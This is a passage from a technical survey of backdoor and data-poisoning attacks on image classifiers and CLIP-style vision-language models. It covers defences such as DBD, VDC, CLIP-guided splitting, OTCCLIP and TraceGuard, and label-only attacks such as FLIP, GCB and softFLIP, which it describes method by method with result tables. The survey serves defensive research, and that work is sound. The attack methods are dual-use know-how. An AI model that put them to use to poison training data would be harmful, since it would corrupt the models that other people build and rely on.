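A defender who can't rely on a public model can learn features from the suspect images themselves, provided the labels stay out of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, built a defence called DBD on this idea. They observed that after ordinary training the poisoned images form a cluster of their own in feature space. After training without labels, each poisoned image lies near images of its true class. DBD has three stages:

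1. It removes all the labels and trains the network's feature layers by self-supervised learning. The training makes randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and teaches the network to give copies of the same image similar vectors and copies of different images different ones.
2. It freezes those layers, restores the labels and trains only the final layers on them. It then keeps the labels of the half of the examples with the lowest loss.
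3. It drops the other labels and trains the whole network on both halves by semi-supervised learning, in which the network's own predictions stand in for the missing labels.

The second stage treats poisoned examples as ordinary labelling noise. A truck image containing the trigger has a vector close to those of other trucks, and the final layers can't change that vector. They learn to classify vectors in that region as trucks, so the label "bird" keeps a high loss. In ordinary training that loss soon falls, because the network can learn features for the trigger. Huang and colleagues used a loss function designed for noisy labels, which widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples.

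Their experiments support this account. When they replaced the self-supervised features with features from ordinary training and left the rest of DBD unchanged, four attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 98% of the time. With self-supervised features, the first two stages alone reduced the success rate to 5–7%, but accuracy on clean images was only about 82%. The third stage raised accuracy to 91–92% and reduced every attack's success rate to below 2%.

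### DBD and its successors in later tests

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, introduced a faster successor called ASD. It starts from ten trusted images per class and gradually adds the training examples with the lowest loss, while using all the others without their labels. Some clean images are so difficult that their loss stays as high as the loss on poisoned images. To find them, ASD trains a temporary copy of the network for one pass with all the labels. The loss on poisoned images drops quickly, so ASD adds the images whose loss drops least. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.1% with ASD and 17.0% with DBD, and ASD took less than a quarter of the time. But when four of the 100 trusted images were poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded about 99% of the time.

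D-BR, from *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, instead picks out suspect examples by how much their feature vectors change after a transformation such as rotation. In a backdoored network, the vectors of poisoned images change more than those of clean images. D-BR then repairs the network.

In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, which uses a vision-language model as the judge, with all three defences and others on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for eight of the eleven attacks they tested.

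| Attack | Kind | No defence | DBD | ASD | D-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Dirty-label | 93.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Blend | Dirty-label | 99.8 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| IAB | Dirty-label | 94.9 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 84.8 |
| SIG | Clean-label | 93.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 49.6 |
| Label-consistent | Clean-label | 98.4 | 98.3 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| CTRL | Clean-label | 95.9 | 57.8 | 89.3 | 98.3 |
| FLIP | Label-only | 99.2 | 1.6 | 62.2 | 22.1 |
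| GCB | Label-only | 100.0 | 6.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

DBD did well against BadNets and both label-only attacks, as a check on labels should. Its failure against Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, is harder to explain, because the labels in that attack are wrong. Huang and colleagues had reported that the same kind of attack succeeded only 1.7% of the time, also with 5% of the whole set poisoned. Gao and colleagues found a success rate of 0.7% on CIFAR-10 but 99.9% on traffic signs. For IAB, which gives each image its own trigger, they found 100% on CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues found 0%. DBD seems either to remove a dirty-label backdoor almost completely or to leave it intact, and small differences in the set-up may decide which. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to DBD's second stage, which can plant the backdoor in the final layers because it trains them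 on all the labels, including the poisoned ones.

The results for the label-consistent attack also conflict. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.3% with 25% of the target class poisoned, while Xu and colleagues reported 98.3% with 50% poisoned. The higher poisoning rate may explain the difference. According to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, attack success after DBD, D-BR or activation clustering mostly rises with the poisoning rate, probably because the filters miss more poisoned examples.

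DBD is also slow. In Xu and colleagues' tests it took about seven and a half hours, compared with 17 minutes for ordinary training.

### Why removing the labels fails when they were right

DBD depends on a conflict between an image's features and its label. SIG creates no such conflict because it adds a faint wave pattern to images that already belong to the target class. A poisoned image of a bird has a vector close to those of other birds, so the label "bird" has a low loss and DBD will probably keep the label. The third stage then trains the whole network on birds that have both the trigger and the label "bird", much as ordinary training would. If DBD instead puts the image in the half whose labels it drops, little changes, because the network's own prediction replaces the label and is usually "bird" for a picture of a bird.

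The trigger also stays in the images during the first stage. It can survive the cropping and recolouring, which Huang and colleagues expected to damage it too badly for the network to learn. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) introduced CTRL, an attack on self-supervised training, and found such training about as vulnerable to backdoors as training with labels.

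## Using vision-language models to judge whether image and label agree

DINOv2, the public image model in Dey and Islam's test, can place a mislabelled truck among other trucks, but it doesn't connect them with the word "truck". The test still has to get the names from the suspect labels, so it fails if too many of the neighbouring labels are wrong. A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together, so it can compare each image directly with the meaning of its label, without relying on the other labels in the dataset.

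### How CLIP judges a label it was never trained to predict

Most of these defences use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. In training, the networks learn to produce similar vectors for an image and its own text, and dissimilar vectors for an image and the text of other images.

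To use CLIP as a classifier, a defender writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a bird", and measures the similarity between the image's vector and the vector of each sentence. A standard formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(label j | image) = exp(s_j / τ) ÷ Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

Here s_j is the image's similarity to the sentence for label j, the sum runs over all the labels, and τ is a small constant that controls how much of the probability goes to the best match. Suppose a picture of a truck has a similarity of 0.28 to the "truck" sentence and 0.20 to the "bird" sentence, and τ is 0.01. "Truck" is then e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as "bird", so the label loss for "bird" is at least 8.

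A defender can use this label loss just like the one from a trusted classifier, without training anything. The method needs no clean sample because its only dataset-specific input is the list of label names. CLIP was not trained on the attacker's examples, so it has not learned from them that a pattern in the corner means "bird".

However, CLIP is usually less accurate than a network trained for the task. Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 89.8%, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary trained network. A defender who flagged every image for which CLIP predicted a different label would flag about 5,000 of the 50,000 training images even without an attack. The defences below therefore either combine several judgements about each image or use CLIP only to rank the images.

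### Asking questions about the label

*VDC*, short for Versatile Data Cleanser, replaces the single similarity score with a series of questions. ChatGPT first writes several questions for each label, to which the answer should be "yes" if the label is right. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, then answers them for each image with that label. It also describes the image in general terms, and ChatGPT decides whether the description and the label refer to the same object. The score is the share of answers that fit the label:

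score = number of answers that fit the label ÷ number of questions

VDC flags an image if its score is below 0.5. On CIFAR-10 there are four specific questions and two general ones per image, so at least four of the six answers must go against the label. This keeps one bad question or wrong answer from deciding the result. Some of the questions are weak. One of those for "gorilla" is whether the animal is a primate, which is also true of a chimpanzee. For a test on dog breeds, the designers told ChatGPT to write questions that distinguish the breeds.

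VDC was tested against six attacks on three datasets. ImageNet-100 contains 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Dog contains ten breeds of dog. The rates in the table are averages over the six attacks.

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 4,500 | 99.91% | 2.75% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50,000 | 4,950 | 99.94% | 1.55% |
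| ImageNet-Dog | 8,000 | 720 | 98.68% | 4.12% |

Within each dataset, VDC's false positive rate was the same for all six attacks. VDC checks each image separately, so poisoning other images can't change its verdict on a clean one. For the same reason, the amount of poison has little effect on how well VDC detects it. With only 450 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it still caught at least 99.5% of them under every attack. Detectors that look for patterns across the dataset are less stable. Confusion training, the best of the seven compared, caught 97.9% of the poison in CIFAR-10 using 2,000 clean images, with a false positive rate of only 0.48%, but it caught 63.2% on the dog breeds.

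The designers also tried a simpler check with CLIP, which flagged an image if its similarity to its label's sentence was below 0.2. It caught between 28% and 52% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and between 4% and 13% on ImageNet-Dog. The fixed threshold is probably much of the reason it missed so many. An image of a husky labelled "Chihuahua" is still fairly similar to "a photo of a Chihuahua" because both describe dogs, so the defender can detect the error only by comparing that similarity with the image's similarity to "a photo of a husky". The label loss includes this comparison.

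To reach this accuracy on CIFAR-10, VDC needs InstructBLIP to give 300,000 answers and ChatGPT to evaluate 100,000 of them. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. The result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of model, though. When another model, Otter, replaced InstructBLIP, VDC still caught more than 96% of the poisoned images under each attack.

One of the six attacks was SIG, normally a clean-label attack. The VDC paper instead added SIG's wave pattern to images from other classes and changed their labels, as it did for all the attacks. The true positive rate of 99.84% for SIG on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that the wave doesn't prevent InstructBLIP from recognising the picture, not that VDC can detect clean-label attacks. A bird with the wave pattern and the label "bird" should get a high score, and the paper lists clean-label attacks among VDC's limitations.

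VDC also can't distinguish poisoned images from accidentally mislabeled ones. In another CIFAR-10 test, 9% of the images were poisoned and another 10% had ordinary labeling errors. VDC flagged 99.4% of the two groups combined. Confusion training found 47%, almost exactly the poisoned share of the bad images, so it probably found the poisoned images and missed the labeling errors. Confident learning, which used a network trained on the suspect data, found 36%, which would fit the opposite pattern of finding many of the labeling errors and missing most of the poisoned images.

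### How many of the flagged images are poisoned

The table applies VDC's CIFAR-10 rates to a training set of 50,000 images with different amounts of poison.

| Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of all flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (9%) | 4,496 | 1,251 | 78% |
| 500 (1%) | 500 | 1,361 | 27% |
| 75 (0.15%) | 75 | 1,373 | 5% |

The last row has the number of poisoned images that Turner and colleagues found sufficient for a very effective backdoor. VDC then flags about 1,448 images, and 19 out of 20 are clean. Correcting the wrong labels in the original dataset wouldn't help much. CIFAR-10 probably contains about 270 of them, so at least 1,100 of the false alarms must be correct labels that VDC misjudged.

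These false alarms do little harm if the defender deletes every flagged image, because they make up less than 3% of the dataset and the deletion also removes nearly all the poison. Removing the flagged images from the sets with 9% poison and retraining cut the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. Turner and colleagues' small classifier, by contrast, could expose the attack but not remove it.

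A defender could check for an attack by counting VDC's flagged images by label. If the 1,373 false alarms were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have about 137, and the target class would have 75 more. But some classes are harder to judge than others, so an excess of that size would justify a closer look at the class but wouldn't prove an attack.

### Combining CLIP with the suspect network

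Xu and colleagues' CLIP-guided defence doesn't require the defender to decide which images to delete. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data as usual, backdoor included, and then gives every training image two scores. The first is the image's label loss under CLIP, where a high value suggests a wrong label. The second is its label loss under the suspect network after only five passes through the data, where a low value is suspicious because networks tend to learn triggers early. The second score is meant for clean-label attacks, in which there is no wrong label for CLIP to detect.

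The method ranks the images by each score and splits the dataset as follows:

- The suspicious set contains the 10% of images with the highest loss under CLIP and the 10% with the lowest loss under the suspect network.
- The clean set contains the images that are outside both the highest 20% under CLIP and the lowest 20% under the suspect network.
- The remaining images go into neither set.

With ranks, the defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate. But the suspicious set always contains between 10% and 20% of the data, even if there is no attack. In the main tests, 5% of the whole dataset was poisoned, so at least half of the suspicious set was clean.

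The defender then continues training the suspect network with three terms in the loss:

total loss = relearning + λ₁ × unlearning + λ₂ × distillation

The relearning term is the usual label loss on the clean set. The unlearning term lowers the probability the network gives to the stated labels in the suspicious set, which weakens the link between trigger and target label. The distillation term pulls the network's probabilities on the suspicious set towards CLIP's. For a truck labelled "bird", this replaces the wrong label with CLIP's prediction, which is probably "truck". For a clean image put in the suspicious set by mistake, CLIP's prediction is usually the correct label, so the mistake does the network little harm. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

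All three terms were necessary. Relearning alone left an average attack success rate of 86.3%, so a backdoor can survive further training on data chosen to exclude the trigger. Adding unlearning reduced the rate to 53.5%, adding distillation instead reduced it to 13.5%, and adding both reduced it to 0.1%.

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 0.2% over eleven attacks and never exceeded 0.7%, compared with averages between 43% and 46% for DBD, ASD and D-BR. Average accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%, and the defence added less than three minutes to ordinary training. The average attack success rate was also 1% or less on CIFAR-100, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned instead of 5%, the average success rate was 1.0%.

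Xu and colleagues also ran the defence with only one of the two scores. The table shows the remaining attack success rate, in per cent.

| Kind of attack | CLIP's score only | Suspect network's score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, fixed trigger | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Dirty-label, other triggers | 4.7 | 57.7 | 0.3 |
| Clean-label | 46.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Label-only | 3.6 | 38.7 | 0.2 |

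The first column shows how well a content-label check works on its own. It almost eliminated every kind of attack that uses wrong labels, including the label-only attacks. The check was much weaker against clean-label attacks but still had some effect, possibly because some of these attacks make the images harder to recognise, which can raise their loss under CLIP. The suspect network's score, by contrast, worked well on clean-label attacks and simple triggers but badly on many of the others.

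An image enters the suspicious set if either score marks it, so the combination catches every poisoned image that either score catches, and its false positive rate is at most the sum of the two scores' rates. Xu and colleagues turned this into a formal guarantee on the quality of the split. The guarantee assumes that both scores separate poisoned images from clean ones reasonably well and that neither score depends on the images being scored. The second condition doesn't hold in their experiments, because the suspect network was trained on the same images.

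A defender can also use the clean set in place of the trusted images that several methods for repairing a backdoored network need. Mode connectivity repair left an average attack success rate of 56.2% when it had trusted images amounting to 5% of the training data, but only 10.9% with the clean set. The results of fine-pruning and I-BAU hardly changed. The clean set's size, around 70% of the data, may explain the improvement better than its purity does.

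### When the judge is weak or has a backdoor

The defence assumes that CLIP can recognise the images. To test this, Xu and colleagues added random noise to CLIP's output until its accuracy fell to 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on the ImageNet subset. With this noise, no attack they tested succeeded more than 5% of the time, though the repaired networks became less accurate.

They also tried three attacks on each of 17 datasets with unmodified CLIP. The clear failure was on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy is 13.4%. An attack called BPP, whose trigger is a slight coarsening of the image's colours, still succeeded 100% of the time. CLIP's accuracy on SVHN is higher than the noisy CLIP's on CIFAR-100, but guessing would get about 10% right on SVHN, which has only ten classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100. The defence seems to depend on how far CLIP's accuracy is above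 chance. The two other attacks on SVHN, one dirty-label and one clean-label, succeeded only 0.1% and 8.6% of the time after the defence, because the suspect network's score still worked.

Using a better vision-language model fixed the failure. The next table shows results for the BPP attack on SVHN and on PCAM, a medical image dataset with two classes, using different versions of CLIP.

| Dataset | Version of CLIP | Its accuracy | Attack success rate after defence |
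|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Original | 13.4% | 100% |
| SVHN | Trained on LAION-400M | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| SVHN | Trained on LAION-2B | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| PCAM | Original | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| PCAM | Biomedical (BiomedCLIP) | 60.1% | 15.8% |
| PCAM | Medical (PubMedCLIP) | 62.7% | 6.1% |

None of these judges would be good enough to relabel the data, but a rough ranking is apparently enough for the retraining to work. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a successful defense, though. On a dataset of pet breeds, where CLIP is 87.3% accurate, the BPP attack still succeeded 12.4% of the time.

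The defence also assumes that CLIP has no backdoor of its own, which is uncertain because CLIP is trained on web-scale data. In the worst case, CLIP has the same trigger and target label as the suspect data, so it would classify a triggered truck as a bird and accept the label "bird". Xu and colleagues tested this case with the BadNets trigger, and the attack success rate after the defence was only 0.1%. They attribute this to the suspect network's score, which detects such a simple trigger without CLIP. Against more complex triggers, that score alone left a success rate of 57.7%, so a backdoored CLIP that shared one of those triggers might well defeat the defence. Attackers who knew about the defence and tried to make their images less conspicuous to one score or the other succeeded at most 2.4% of the time.

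For specialised images, a defender can also use the general model only as a starting point. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, train a first detector on curated clean images and on synthetic pictures from a multimodal model, then repeatedly refine it on the examples it most confidently marks as clean. They report that it finds faulty data better than existing methods on aerial photographs and pet breeds. Unlike VDC, however, it needs clean images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, use newer judges, including the question-answering model Qwen2.5-VL, to check a deployed network's predictions instead of its training labels.

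### Captions instead of labels

An attacker can also poison CLIP's own training data, which consist of images with captions. The attacker usually adds a trigger to some images and gives them captions that name the target, such as "an image of cat" for a deer. Poisoning as little as 0.01% of the training pairs can be enough to implant a backdoor, according to earlier findings cited in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could cheaply control that share of LAION-400M.

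The content-label check extends easily to image-caption pairs. The defender uses an existing CLIP model to measure the similarity between each image and its caption, then removes the least similar pairs. The check is harder with web captions than with class labels, though, because many unpoisoned captions describe their images badly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested it on CC3M, a collection of about three million pairs, with 0.5% of them poisoned. Its AUROC averaged 0.96 over nine attacks, so a poisoned pair nearly always had a lower similarity than a clean one. But catching every poisoned pair required a threshold so high that the check also flagged 45.8% of the clean ones. In a set of three million, the defender would lose almost 1.4 million clean pairs to remove 15,000 poisoned ones.

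The paper's own method, CASCADE, reduces this to 5.8%, or about 170,000 clean pairs. It first uses an image-captioning model to produce a text vector for each picture, and measures how much better this vector matches the picture than the actual caption does. This comparison allows for pictures that match any text poorly. The 100 pairs with the largest gap become a reference set of probable poison. An attacker's captions resemble one another because they all name the same target, so CASCADE accepts a doubtful pair as clean only if its caption is unusually far from the reference captions. This second stage doesn't check whether picture and caption agree, but most of the method's usefulness depends on it. The first stage alone left so little clean data that a model trained on it reached 30.2% accuracy on ImageNet. With both stages, accuracy was 58.2%, close to the 59.7% from clean data, and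 the average attack success rate was 0.12%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, OTCCLIP, keeps all the pictures and changes their captions. During training, it compares each picture with a pool of 10,000 captions and pairs it with the one that fits best. A picture of a deer with a caption about a cat should then get a caption about a deer or something similar. Earlier versions of this idea compared one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption, which can miss details. OTCCLIP compares parts of the image with individual words. It treats the comparison as a transport problem, in which matching image patch u to word v has a cost C(u,v) of one minus their similarity:

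mismatch = smallest possible Σ T(u,v) × C(u,v)

T(u,v) is how much weight the match moves from patch u to word v, and each patch and each word has a fixed total weight. The total cost is low if every part of the picture has a fitting word. The actual method adds a small term to speed up the calculation.

On one million pairs from CC3M, four backdoor attacks succeeded between 71% and 99% of the time without a defence and at most 0.3% of the time with OTCCLIP. RoCLIP, which matches whole images with whole captions, reduced the success rate to between 5% and 26%. SafeCLIP, which sorts the pairs into safe and risky groups, reduced it to at most 5.5%, but Zhang and colleagues note that it can put over 70% of the clean data in the risky group. OTCCLIP's check is less independent than those in the earlier defences, because the network that chooses the new captions is still learning from the suspect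 data. The training has to break up the poisoned pairs before the network learns from them.

OTCCLIP reduced the success rate of one of the four attacks, a label-consistent one, to 0%. As with VDC and SIG, the name may be misleading. Zhang and colleagues describe adding triggers to randomly selected images and pairing them with captions for the target, so most of those captions probably didn't fit. If a poisoned image already has a fitting caption, replacing it with another that fits would leave the trigger connected with the same subject.

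In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the checks on attacks of that kind, running similarity filtering, VDC and their own method on 19 attacks on image-text data. In the first two attacks in the table, the caption contradicts the picture, while Shadowcast and MP-Nav use pairs that look plausible. All figures are percentages.

| | Similarity filtering | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
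| Poison caught: Patch Backdoor | 97.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Poison caught: MM-Poison | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Poison caught: Shadowcast | 0.0 | 14.0 | 100.0 |
| Poison caught: MP-Nav | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Poison caught: average of 19 attacks | 36.5 | 46.9 | 98.4 |
| Clean pairs flagged: average | 4.6 | 23.0 | 5.4 |

VDC's false positive rate was more than eight times as high as on CIFAR-10. A caption or instruction contains much more than the name of one object, so the judge has more chances to report a mismatch where there is none.

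TraceGuard doesn't examine pairs in isolation. It relies on the fact that a small number of poisoned pairs can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they should have something in common. One of its six measures applies the neighbour comparison to captions. It finds the ten images most similar to a given image and averages the similarity between their captions and its own:

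support = (1/k) × Σ similarity(caption of the image, caption of neighbour j), with k = 10

Low support means that similar pictures usually come with different text. Another measure detects phrases that recur across the dataset. A harmless pair can score high or low on any one measure, so TraceGuard selects pairs that stand out in several rankings and uses the data to set how many to remove.

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from datasets that contained no poison, and 20% when the data came from mixed sources. It also missed the poison of one attack, BadCLIP++, at every poisoning rate below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. Detecting most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack then succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than before filtering. In a separate test, removing only the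 poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned pairs reduced it to 1.6%.

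## Attacks that change only the labels

A label-only attacker has to make a network respond to a trigger without adding the trigger to any training image. The attacker can pick a trigger that some of the images already contain and relabel those images, or find wrong labels that affect training in the same way as an ordinary poisoned dataset. In both cases the wrong labels are the only evidence of the attack in the training data, so checking whether inputs match their labels matters most against these attacks.

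### Ordinary objects as the trigger

*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on multi-label models, which list every kind of object in a picture instead of choosing one label. The trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. The attacker finds the training images that contain all three and falsifies their lists by omitting an object, adding one that isn't there, or swapping one for another. In the main test, the attacker omitted the traffic light. The trained network still recognised traffic lights in other pictures but usually missed them when a person and a car were also present.

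On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories, the attacker falsified the lists of about 1,200 images (1.5%). Two kinds of network then missed the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of the test images containing the whole combination. The highest rate at any point in training was 98.2%. On two editions of Pascal VOC, a smaller collection, the trigger was a person and a car, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% to 93.8% of cases after 5% of the lists were falsified. These rates count only images that a clean network gets right, because clean networks also missed the object in 9% to 37% of cases. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

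### Features that some images already have

Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024) objected in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* that Chen and colleagues' attacker has to find a scene with the right objects and can't turn an arbitrary picture into a triggered one. Chen and colleagues' method also doesn't apply to models that give each image a single label. Rong and colleagues' attack uses a feature that some images in every class have. For example, if every picture taken on a cloudy day had the target label, a network might learn to give that label to any cloudy picture. The feature they used is a weighted sum of the pixel values in one corner, which the attacker can raise by changing the corner slightly.

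The researchers gave the target label to the 5% of images with the highest sums. On CIFAR-10, the attack then succeeded on 89.9% of test images that already had the feature and on 48.2% of those the attacker had modified. The relabelled images came from a fairly random mix of classes, so the researchers expected them to be hard to notice. But if the feature is about equally common in every class, the attack increases the target class from 5,000 images to about 7,250. In a balanced dataset, counting the labels would reveal the increase.

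Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, needed far fewer wrong labels. Their attack, GCB, trains an image-generating network to find a natural variation that another network can easily recognise, such as a background colour. The attacker relabels the images that show it most strongly, and later uses the generator to redraw an input so that it shows the variation too. They derived a lower bound on the result:

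attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε

Among real images with the feature, δ is the share that the trained model fails to give the target label. The quantity ε measures how much the distribution of redrawn images differs from that of these real images, from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The attack therefore works if the model learns the feature reliably and the generator reproduces it well.

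On CIFAR-10, relabelling 45 images, or 0.1% of those outside the target class, gave a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, relabelling the same share gave only 45.9%, but relabelling 0.5% gave 92.1%. In these tests the generator also received the true class of each input. The attacker has to alter the whole image, so a sticker on a stop sign wouldn't be enough.

### FLIP

FLIP, Jha and colleagues' attack, works with a trigger that appears in none of the training images. The attacker first trains a network on an ordinary poisoned dataset, with the trigger on the images, and records how the training changes the network's parameters. The attacker then searches for labels that would make clean images change the parameters in the same way. For a recorded step from θ to θ_poisoned, the search minimises

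mismatch = ‖θ_labels − θ_poisoned‖² ÷ ‖θ − θ_poisoned‖²

where θ_labels stands for the parameters after a step on clean images with the candidate labels. If the mismatch were zero at every step, training on clean images would produce the same backdoored network. The search gives each image a score for every class, and the attacker changes only the labels for which a wrong class leads the right one by the most.

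The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker wanted trucks with a faint wave pattern to be classified as deer.

| Labels changed | Share of training set | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

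When the trigger had to work on images from every other class, 1,000 changed labels gave 88.9%. The choice of trigger also matters, since even 1,500 changed labels gave only 29.9% when the trigger was three altered pixels.

FLIP depends on choosing the right images to relabel. Relabelling 1,000 random images from the source class gave a success rate of only 16.2%. Relabelling all 5,000 raised the success rate to 94.9% but lowered the network's accuracy to 83.0%. This hardly counts as a backdoor, because the network had learned the wrong label for the whole class.

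Most of the wrong labels are easy to spot, however carefully the attacker chooses them. Dey and Islam found that, of the 1,500 labels changed in the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 belonged to pictures of trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer". A judge can see that these labels are wrong without knowing anything about the trigger.

### People and models that supply labels

Chen and colleagues had in mind a dishonest labelling contractor, who sees the whole dataset. A single crowd worker sees much less, which makes FLIP less effective. With 1,500 changed labels, its success rate was 92.4% when the attacker knew 60% of the training images, but only 21.8% when the attacker knew 20%. A contractor or a large group of colluding workers could therefore use FLIP more easily than one person could. GCB needs less access and reached 90.3% on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data. Xu and colleagues recommend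 having several parties label and audit the data. If each label requires a majority, one dishonest annotator can't change it alone.

The labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of an existing teacher network. People had regarded this as a defence against backdoors. In one of Jha and colleagues' tests, an ordinary backdoored teacher gave the target label to 99.9% of triggered images, but its student did so for only 0.2%. The student's training images contained no trigger, so they never activated the teacher's backdoor.

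A variant called softFLIP gets round this by changing the teacher's outputs on clean images. These outputs are soft labels, which divide the probability among several classes:

soft label = α × true label + (1 − α) × attacker's label

With α at 0.8, the attack succeeded 86.1% of the time on one network and 99.0% on another. With α at 0.9, the rates fell to 33.6% and 25.3%. In both cases the true class has at least 80% of the probability in every label, so a check of only the most probable class would find nothing wrong. Keeping only the teacher's top answer for each image would restore the correct labels here, but it would also discard the information about the other classes that makes distillation useful.

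### What each defence looks for

Xu and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 that rely on very different evidence. The table shows the attack success rate (%) that remained after each defence, with 5% of the data poisoned. It includes BadNets as an ordinary attack with a visible trigger.

| Defence | Main evidence | BadNets | FLIP | GCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
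| ABL | Loss that falls quickly in training | 1.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| EP | Neurons with unusual activity | 0.8 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| DBD | Conflict between the label and features learned without labels | 2.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| CLIP-guided | Conflict between the label and CLIP's reading, plus low early loss | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

ABL, the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, can catch a BadNets image of a truck labelled "deer" because the trigger makes the image's loss drop quickly. A FLIP image has the same wrong label but no trigger. It is hard for the network to fit, so its loss stays high and ABL probably picks out easy clean images instead. GCB's attack reached nearly 100% success on test images after four passes through the data, while the network was still slow to fit the relabelled training images.

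DBD and the CLIP-guided defence don't need a trigger in the training images, because they check whether each label fits its image. However, DBD failed against the clean-label attack SIG, while ABL reduced SIG's success rate to 0.4%.

A defender might also remove the images with the highest loss. Dey and Islam tried this with a network that had already fitted many of FLIP's wrong labels. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, they also had to delete 14,382 clean images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack. Comparing DINOv2 features with class averages caught the same share but removed only 69 and 2,082 clean images, respectively.

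The poisoned network's features can still help defend against these attacks, however. SPECTRE, which looks for statistically unusual feature vectors within each class, reduced FLIP's success rate to 1.7% in Jha and colleagues' tests, while activation clustering left it at 86.3%. Dey and Islam reproduced the SPECTRE result but found that it required deleting 10,000 of the 50,000 images. The comparison with class averages lowered the success rate slightly further and deleted only 2,981. In the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE again deleted 10,000 images, but the attack's success rate was still 51.3%.

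Software for finding label errors can miss these attacks. Xu and colleagues ran CleanLab, an implementation of confident learning, on GCB's data. Many poisoned images received label confidences as high as those of clean images, probably because the network that supplied the predictions had learned the backdoor. Five training methods designed for noisy labels also failed, perhaps because GCB's wrong labels follow a consistent rule, unlike random mistakes.

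### Wrong labels that are nearly right

A content-label check works less well when the attacker chooses a similar class. Dey and Islam's comparison with class averages left attack success rates of 24% to 25% for dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. In each of these pairs, some images could take the new label without their neighbours outvoting it. There were no such images in 29 of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, including truck to deer. Whether a pair has such images may predict where the check will work, but Dey and Islam tested only truck to deer among the 29.

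An attacker who knows about the check can relabel only images for which the new label looks plausible. In an attack that relabelled trucks as deer, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7% when the attacker could relabel an image only if at least a tenth of its neighbours had the new label.

Attackers can evade detection more easily when the classes are similar. In the dog-to-cat attack, when the attacker targeted the comparison with class averages, that check detected only 1.4% of the wrong labels. The simpler neighbour vote detected 58.5% of the same labels. But the plausible labels also made a much weaker backdoor. Attacks designed to evade one of the two checks succeeded 14% to 24% of the time after either check had deleted 5% of the data, and their success rates were only four or five percentage points higher without any defence. The original attack had succeeded about 95% of the time.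 This attacker chose only which labels to change, though, and one who also optimised the new labels might do better.

### Missing labels

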